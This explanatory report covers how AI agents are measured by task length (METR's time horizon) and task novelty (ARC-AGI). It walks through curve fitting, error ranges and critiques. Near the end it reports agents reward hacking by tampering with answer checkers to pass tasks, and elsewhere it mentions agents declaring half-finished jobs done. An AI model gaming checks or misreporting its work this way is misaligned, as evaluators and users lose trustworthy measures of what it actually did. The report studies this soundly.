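# Long tasks and novel tasks as measures of what AI agents can do

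## What counts as a long task and what counts as a novel one

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task step by step. It takes an action, such as running a command, opening a web page or making a move in a game, then uses the result to choose the next one, until it finishes or uses up its budget. Agents now write software, fill in forms and help run experiments, and anyone who wants to give them work needs a way to judge how much they can do. Researchers have built two main kinds of test for this, which measure how long a task an agent can complete without help and how well it does on tasks unlike those in its training.

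Tests of novelty go back to François Chollet's 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The essay proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills rather than by its performance at any one task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Tests of length come mostly from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating an agent by how long humans take to do the tasks it completes half the time.

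Tests of long tasks and tests of novel tasks can give very different impressions of the same generation of models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in February 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours of a human programmer's work, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. In March the best AI systems scored below 1% on the ARC Prize Foundation's new set of small puzzle games, most of which people can solve in a few minutes. Readers need definitions of "long" and "novel" to make sense of these results, because people use both words to mean several different things.

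### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A model produces only output, usually text. The harness (some papers call it a scaffold) is the software that turns this output into actions. It shows the model what has happened so far, runs the commands the model writes, stores notes for later and tries again when a tool fails. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that the length of task an agent can handle is often limited more by the harness than by the model.

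The choice of harness can change a score greatly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on the puzzle games with a harness adapted to its provider and 62.7% with the neutral harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Kwa and colleagues count the harness as part of the "agent", while Chen and colleagues treat it as separate. Under either usage, a score describes a model in a particular harness and is hard to interpret if the harness isn't reported.

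A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare agents. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, all scored automatically by a computer. Automatic scoring is convenient, but it limits the kinds of tasks a benchmark can include. Lee points out that most benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas a task in a real workplace often depends on other tasks and other people. Its goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was any good.

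Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task or an equivalent one. An average success rate is a poor measure of it. An agent that succeeds in 50% of its attempts across a benchmark may solve half the tasks every time and the rest never, or it may have an even chance on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can depend on the model for some of this work if they can tell in advance which group a job belongs to. Otherwise, their odds of success on a given job are closer to even.

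### Task length, running time and step count

Task length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. In the examples from Kwa and colleagues' paper, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data takes eight hours. Task length measures how difficult the agent's work is, and testers express it in human time because people are the most familiar standard of comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also sorts the company's internal research tasks by estimated hours of human work.

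The measured length of a task depends a lot on who is timed doing it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and an experienced colleague perhaps much less.

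Running time is how long the agent itself works without human intervention. People often confuse it with task length, partly because METR's headline measure is called the "time horizon". The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's FAQ states that this is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They look up less, and they often write in one go what a programmer would build up through many small edits. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may well finish a 12-hour task in much less than 12 hours.

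Running time also varies between models on identical work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, in which Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 75. Astra also scored higher, 72.6% against 65.7%. These are the developer's own figures, but they illustrate how a better agent can take less time on tasks that are no shorter for a human. An agent could also spend half an hour on the one-minute Wikipedia question because the server is slow and the agent keeps reloading the page and rereading its own notes, but the question would still be a one-minute task.

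Step count is the number of actions that a task requires or that an agent takes. Chen and colleagues call this a task's "horizon", so a "long-horizon task" in their survey need not be a long task in METR's sense. They distinguish step count from two properties of the system: how much text a model can take in at once, and whether information survives between sessions. A model with a short context can still work through a task of many steps if the harness summarises as it goes, though the summaries may lose a detail that matters later.

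Now consider an agent that copies 3,000 customer records, one by one, from an old database into a new one. The job takes many thousands of actions, and a person would need days for it, but the last record demands no more thought than the first. METR deals with this sort of case explicitly: a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because one could hand the pieces to a thousand people. METR's typical long task is instead something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. So the pieces have to depend on each other before their lengths add up. (The copying job is not therefore safe to leave to an agent. Even a small rate of slips will spoil some records out of 3,000.)

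### Degrees of novelty

A task is novel for a model when its training provided neither the solution nor the method for finding it. Novelty is a matter of degree, and judging how novel a task is involves some guesswork, because developers seldom publish what is in their training data.

The least novel tasks are new instances of a known kind. One of METR's tasks gives the agent some example files and has it write a script that converts data from one format to another. The files are new, but scripts like this must be among the most common things in any large collection of code. Tasks that combine known parts in a new way are a little more novel. The eight-hour task on trading strategies requires custom code for graphics chips. Both subjects are familiar to programmers, but few people will have published work that combines them.

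A new domain is harder still, because the parts themselves are unfamiliar. An example is a programming language that only one company uses and whose manual has never been made public. Even with the manual and a clear assignment, the agent has to learn the vocabulary before it can do anything with the language. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's reasoning models can automate work where the underlying model knows enough about the domain and correctness can be checked exactly, and that they show limited ability outside such domains.

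A failure in an unfamiliar domain, though, is not always a failure to cope with novelty. In a note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet could manage only about two minutes' worth of making coffee in the physical world. A model trained on much of the internet has surely learned how coffee is made, so the likelier obstacle is seeing and handling the cup. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on looking at a screen than for software work, and it names poor perception as one cause.

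At the top of the scale, the agent knows neither the rules nor the goal. In the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, for example, the agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but no instructions. It must find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. An agent working in the in-house programming language, by contrast, at least knows what it has to produce.

Novelty is relative to a system's training, so a task can be familiar to a model even if it is new to most people. ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019, consists of small coloured grids in which the test-taker must infer a rule from a few examples. Most people who take it have never seen such a puzzle. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles in this format, it sent the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark's name nor its colour code. The model's written reasoning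 still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code the benchmark uses. The Foundation takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. The format was therefore not new to the model, though this doesn't show that it had seen the answers to the private test puzzles.

A task that was novel in 2024 may be routine two years later even if the task itself hasn't changed, and a developer can cause this without copying any test puzzles. It can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this until there are millions of examples. The Foundation believes something like this happened to both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, intentionally or not. Training data that includes test tasks or close copies of them is usually called contaminated, and here the close copies alone would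 be enough to make the tasks routine. Tests of length have the same problem because, as METR observes, anything a computer can grade automatically can also be used as a training exercise.

### Where length and novelty meet

Task length and novelty together give a grid with four cells. The human times in it are rough.

| | Familiar to the model | Novel to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Short for a human** | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia (a minute) | Work out the rules and the aim of a small game without instructions (a few minutes) |
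| **Long for a human** | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it (eight hours) | Settle an open problem in mathematics, or invent a useful new test for AI systems (often weeks or more) |

The trading program sits in the familiar column because its parts are standard, though one could reasonably argue for a place nearer the middle.

An agent can do the Wikipedia task with a method it has seen many times. The trading program also calls for known methods, but the agent must combine many of them and remember in hour six what it decided in hour one. Agents that do every step well can still fail at such a task. Chen and colleagues describe agents losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, or drifting away from the goal.

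In the small game, the agent has much less to keep track of but no method to fall back on. It has to try something, notice what changed, guess at the rules and drop the guess when the next move contradicts it. Persistence alone is not enough, because the ARC Prize Foundation tested its games with up to a million steps of random play and required that this not solve any level beyond the introductory one. An agent that keeps a large software project well organized may therefore get nowhere with a game that a child finishes quickly. That was roughly the situation in March 2026. Astra's score of 62.7% in September, with the neutral harness, shows that such games were out of reach for the models of that spring, but not for agents in general.

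A task that is both long and novel combines the two difficulties and makes each worse, since a wrong guess about the problem in the first week can waste all the careful work that follows. The evidence on such tasks is mixed. OpenAI states that Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. In METR's November 2026 update, however, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

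These two results differ in how easily the work can be checked, which the grid leaves out. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can often check it, but there is no quick way to check whether a new evaluation is worth having. Designing one is a judgment task, in which the agent must decide for itself what good work would be. That may be why the models failed, and length and novelty may have had little to do with it.

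Length and novelty, the two dimensions of the grid, are also not independent. Long tasks tend to produce surprises, as in METR's example of the debugging job where each repair exposes another fault, so a test of length usually includes some novelty even if its designers didn't intend it. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 factors that make work "messier", one of which was whether the task is novel, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Because the score combines all 16 factors, this result doesn't show how much of the drop was due to novelty.

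## How the time horizon is measured

METR computes a time horizon from a set of tasks, how long skilled people take to do each one, and which ones an agent completes. It fits a curve to the agent's results and reads the horizon off the curve. Each step involves choices, some of which can change the horizon by a factor of two or more.

### Tasks, human times and agent runs

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from three suites. The shortest are 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023, which could do few longer tasks. Another 97 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, come from HCAST and take a person between one minute and 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each of which METR rates at eight hours.

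A task of about ten minutes can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common software package. The shortest tasks that could be worthwhile projects in their own right take about an hour. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, picked out a task near the top of the range as an example of the quality of METR's collection. The agent must write code that processes payments from several time zones and currencies without recording any of them twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the human time in METR's data is 23 hours 37 minutes.

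METR got most of its human times by hiring professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and generally worked from the same instructions as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR paid them extra for speed or success, according to *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a reader's review of METR's paper. An attempt failed if the contractor gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

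A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one person finished in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are, because a person who gave up after six hours has no effect on the average. METR still expects its task lengths to be too long overall, since its contractors knew much less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

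METR then tries the model on a small development set, where it picks a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next, the agent attempts each task in the main set several times (eight in the original paper, six now), within limits on time and on the amount of text the model may use. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent passes by reaching a human standard. On HCAST this is the target score that the contractors were also trying to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Some tasks are closely related, so METR gives tasks in larger families less weight, and nine related tasks together count as much as three unrelated ones.

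### Fitting the curve

The curve that METR fits to these results is logistic, an S-shape that runs from 100% for very short tasks down to 0% for very long ones:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task of length t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, whatever β is. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

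Kwa and colleagues adapted this method from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. Psychologists usually estimate the difficulty of each question from how many people get it right. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, which gives the horizon a unit that anyone can understand. But the result then depends on human time being a good measure of difficulty for an AI model.

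For example, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, though later models and suites have superseded its figures. On the suite in use at the time, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so β(ln 289 − ln 27) must equal ln 4. The two logarithms differ by 2.37 and ln 4 is 1.39, so β is about 0.58. With h and β known, the formula gives the chance of success for a task of any length.

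| Task length | Chance of success for Opus 4.5, from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

This curve is rather flat. The model fails one in five tasks that take a person less than half an hour, but the formula still gives it a 22% chance on a task that takes a working week. The 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon for the models in the original paper, and nearly 11 times as long for Opus 4.5.

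A flat curve also makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely, because a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in task length. At the slope of Opus 4.5's curve, an agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length has a horizon twice as long as one that succeeds at 50% of them. Results on a handful of tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot.

The formula also gives a 99% horizon, and for Opus 4.5 it comes to about seven seconds. Taken literally, this would mean that the model is 99% reliable only on tasks about as short as picking the shell script out of four file names. METR never observed any such thing. The figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the tasks that determined its slope, and it is extremely sensitive to that slope. If the 80% horizon had been 40 minutes instead of 27, the 99% horizon would have come out at 25 seconds, nearly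 four times as long. (Other assumptions about how agents fail, such as a constant hazard rate, produce curves of a different shape and so different values at the extremes.)

The formula also assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead fitted the upper limit from the data. The limit stayed close to 100% with the very short SWAA tasks included, but dropped to about 70% without them. The second curve never reaches 80%, so it has no 80% horizon. The commenter had language models do the fitting and checked the results only for plausibility, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The result is consistent with the original paper, though, where success rates jump between the SWAA tasks and the shortest HCAST tasks instead of following a smooth curve.

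METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. In its January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Error ranges, doubling times and the second suite

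METR estimates its uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time on a different random sample of the task families, tasks and runs. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, this gave a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 2 to 21 hours).

The models share much of this error. If the suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's changes less. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

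Shared errors cancel out only while the suite stays the same, and METR has changed it. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or because agents could easily trick the scoring. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, which affected the results less than the task changes did. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The changes for five of them are shown below in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

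| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The new estimates generally fall within the old intervals, and the extra long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 considerably. But the estimates for older models went down while those for newer models went up, which makes progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. For all models since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

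METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones because it added them without strict selection rules. A doubling time therefore needs to be stated with the period and task suite it covers. Estimates of 89 days and seven months may both be correct if they cover different periods or suites.

On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in the regularisation of its fits, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when there is little data. For strong models, data is scarce on the long tasks they should fail, because the suite has few of them. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so values from January or February 2026 are not quite comparable with those on METR's chart after that date.

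### When agents outgrow the suite

A logistic fit places the time horizon between the tasks an agent mostly completes and those it mostly fails. If the agent also completes most of the longest tasks, the fit gives a lower bound on the horizon but hardly any upper bound. METR was close to this point in early 2026. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged task suite as already nearly saturated.

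For example, Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Because the interval was so wide (5 to 66 hours), Lee concludes the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

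On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In the summer the chart still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR cautions against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models.

An experiment on a different suite shows how badly a fit can go wrong without enough hard tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers questions that the model must answer without writing out any reasoning. Astra had saturated ten of the shorter benchmarks in the suite, and the fit put its horizon at 150 minutes. The paper then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate dropped to about 19 minutes, even though there was no new data on the model. The assumed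 failures may have been too pessimistic.

METR responded to saturation with a suite of longer tasks, TH2. It published the first results on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon figures below come from press accounts, not from the post. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, including the judgment tasks on which models did poorly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

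These accounts give no interval for Astra and no list of horizons for other models, so the figure of a working week should be treated as rough. If a working week is 40 hours, it falls within the interval for Opus 4.6. The two estimates also come from different suites, so the figures alone aren't enough to show that Astra has the longer horizon, let alone by how much. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling about every four months between Opus 4.6 in February and Astra in September, which roughly matches the reported trend.

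The doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, also doesn't indicate a sudden speed-up. It is shorter than the seven months in the original paper but longer than the 89 days METR found for models since 2024 on Time Horizon 1.1. Some of these differences presumably come from the tasks used. In its January note, METR concedes that it has never precisely defined the population of tasks that the suite samples, and that different reasonable ways of extending the suite to longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

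### Whether human time is a sound scale

The human times have attracted some of the sharpest criticism. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, accuses METR of "staking their results on an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The sample is unusual. Most of the contractors had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and once failed attempts and very short tasks are excluded, the times for nearly all the remaining tasks in the original suite come from 286 successful attempts. METR's paper states these facts, and the important question is how much they distort the results.

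An error that applies equally to all tasks has little effect on the trend. If ordinary programmers took twice as long as METR's contractors on every task, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues say the trend would still be significant if their absolute values were wrong by a factor of ten. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a tenfold error shifts the date at which agents reach any given horizon by about two years.

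Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious because they distort the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with human time estimates. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own suite for models from 2024. They suggest that one possible reason is that the SWE-bench estimates are too low, particularly for the easier problems, which would make the early models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep.

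METR's own long tasks could have a similar problem, because METR has rarely timed anyone doing them. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, only five have measured human times; the rest have estimates. If the estimators tend to overstate how long big jobs take, the newest models' measured horizons are too long, while those of older models, which fail at these tasks anyway, are hardly affected. Progress would then look faster than it is, or slower if the estimators tend to understate the times. Without more timed attempts, there is no good way to tell. Witkin's complaint about a small sample is strong here, and these are the tasks that matter most for measuring current models.

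Marcus praises the tasks highly but has a more basic objection. He thinks the whole exercise rests on a flawed premise, and he finds it odd to characterise a problem's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to solve it. An easy task can take hours, such as typing up a long document, and an insight that is beyond most people may take only a minute.

METR's data support a weaker version of this objection. When Kwa and colleagues averaged over all their models, human time predicted success rates very well, with an R² of about 0.83 (1 would be a perfect fit). It is much less informative about a single task, because tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. The variation is greater across different kinds of work, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. So human time works tolerably as a scale for a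 broad mix of software tasks, which is how METR uses it, but an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have even odds on any particular 12-hour job.

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's list of differences from real work: a computer must be able to score every task, no other people or agents are involved, few tasks require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes. METR agrees that such differences lower performance, but defends the trend by citing Kwa and colleagues' finding that agents improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau. However, even the messier tasks are automatically scored, so this finding supports the trend only for moderately messy work.

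### The 50% bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result of May 2026, Marcus's central point is that unreliability holds generative AI back, and that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address this. He calls the talk of Mythos having "broken" the chart a red herring, because the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success.

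METR chose the 50% point because it is the only place on the curve that doesn't depend on the slope, and because the data constrain it best, since successes and failures are both plentiful there. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which is still usable. Because the 80% and 50% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, METR expects the true horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, though it has not measured them directly.

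Marcus is right that the 50% horizon does not show how long a job one can safely hand to a model. Opus 4.5's is five hours, but its 80% horizon is only 27 minutes. He is also right that an 80% horizon can still be measured after the 50% horizon exceeds the longest tasks in the suite. The 95% horizon he suggests would be harder to measure. A strong model's 80% point lies among tasks that METR has in reasonable numbers, but its 95% point lies much further along the curve, where broken tasks and the curve's assumed shape affect the estimate more. METR would need a different suite, with many more tasks of short and moderate length.

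### Training towards the tasks, and cheating

The remaining objections concern the agents' scores. *How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could raise its models' horizons without seeing any test tasks. An appendix to the paper that introduced HCAST lists every task by length, with a short description. METR's chart relied on only about 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where several leading models of 2025 had their horizons. It is unclear exactly which listed tasks these are, but most of those listed at 1.5 to 3.5 hours are machine-learning jobs or "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find hidden text. A developer could generate practice material on these topics, or buy it from a data company, and train on it.

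The post shows that this is possible, but not that anyone has done it to improve a METR score. Developers have good commercial reasons to train models for machine learning and cybersecurity anyway. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that models can't memorise them, but this doesn't stop developers from training models on the same topics.

When METR added 73 tasks to its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. If developers had tuned these models narrowly to the original tasks, their horizons should have fallen. The rise is only weak evidence against narrow tuning, because all the new tasks also came from HCAST and may well cover the same topics. A model trained extensively on such work is better at it, but its horizon can mislead people about work that nobody trained it for.

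An agent under test sometimes cheats by getting a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks its answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

When an agent cheats often, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluator treats those runs. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on this choice. Counting a run with cheating as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the agent might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Leaving the run out would probably overstate the agent's ability, since agents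 probably cheat more on tasks they find hard.

The upper end of the range is about 24 times the lower end. At nearly seven working weeks, it is also far longer than the longest task in the original suite, which takes 30 hours, so it shows little more than that the agent got a passing score on most of METR's tasks. The lower end is within what the suite can measure, but it depends on a judgment about what the agent would have done without the shortcuts. METR can avoid that judgment in future tests only by closing the shortcuts before running the agent again.

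## Why success falls as tasks get longer

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p, and that any mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of success is then pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. More generally, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is

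n = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

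The formula does not account for agents fixing their own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at one step in 100, but notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting mistake, so the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps. Repairs take extra steps, but not enough to matter much here. An agent that always repaired its mistakes could go on indefinitely. An agent's error rate on single steps is therefore not enough to predict how long a task it can manage.

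### A constant hazard rate

METR's tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured their length by the time they take a human. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it runs the same risk of a fatal error for every minute of task length, however much of the task it has already done. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% time horizon as the half-life. The agent completes 50% of tasks that are one horizon long, 25% of those two horizons long and 12.5% of those three horizons long.

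Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The prediction is much further off for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's logistic fit gave 27 minutes.

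| Task length | Success of Opus 4.5 with a constant hazard rate | Success in METR's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 40 hours | 0.3% | 22% |

METR's curve is lower than Ord's on short tasks and higher on long ones. Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but other models deviate in the same direction. A constant hazard rate implies that a model's 50% horizon is roughly three times its 80% horizon, but the gap was also wider than that for the models Kwa and colleagues tested.

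Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where t is the task length, s sets the scale and k describes how the hazard rate changes. The hazard rate is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. According to Ord, Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6 and were all significantly below 1.

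With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would be about 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's figure but still too long. Ord had expected a much lower k for this model because of the large gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. He was puzzled that the estimate was similar to those for other models, and he suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to estimate k reliably.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

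A falling hazard rate would mean that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to go wrong in the second, perhaps because by then it understands the problem. But each part of METR's curve comes from different tasks, not from following an agent through one task, and tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper that these differences in difficulty alone could make the hazard rate appear to fall.

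Suppose that half the tasks of every length are so easy that the agent practically never fails them, and the other half are hard, with the agent having a half-life of 37 minutes on them. On 27-minute tasks, it completes all the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, for an overall success rate of 80%. On 289-minute tasks, it completes all the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, so its success rate is about 50%. These lengths match METR's 80% and 50% time horizons for Opus 4.5, even though the hazard rate on each task in the example is constant. As tasks get longer, the average falls quickly at first because the agent fails more of the hard tasks, then slowly because it already fails nearly all of them and still completes the easy ones.

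The example is too simple to match the whole curve, since success would level off at 50%, but a wider range of difficulties solves this. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mix of tasks with constant hazard rates can reproduce any curve of METR's form exactly, as long as the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. The same curve is compatible with hazard rates that rise during each task, so a better fit to the curve can't show what happens within a task.

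Length alone therefore doesn't account for failure. In the example, the agent's chances on a five-hour task depend almost entirely on which half the task belongs to. Real results seem to partly follow this pattern. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases a model's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. GPT-5's results on most of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours were also all-or-nothing, which fits this explanation.

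People deviate from a constant hazard rate even more than agents do. In Kwa and colleagues' data, human success was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, it would have fallen to 0.4% by then. (Ord gives 6%, but this doesn't follow from his rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also notes that the graph combines people of different ability, which would flatten the curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.

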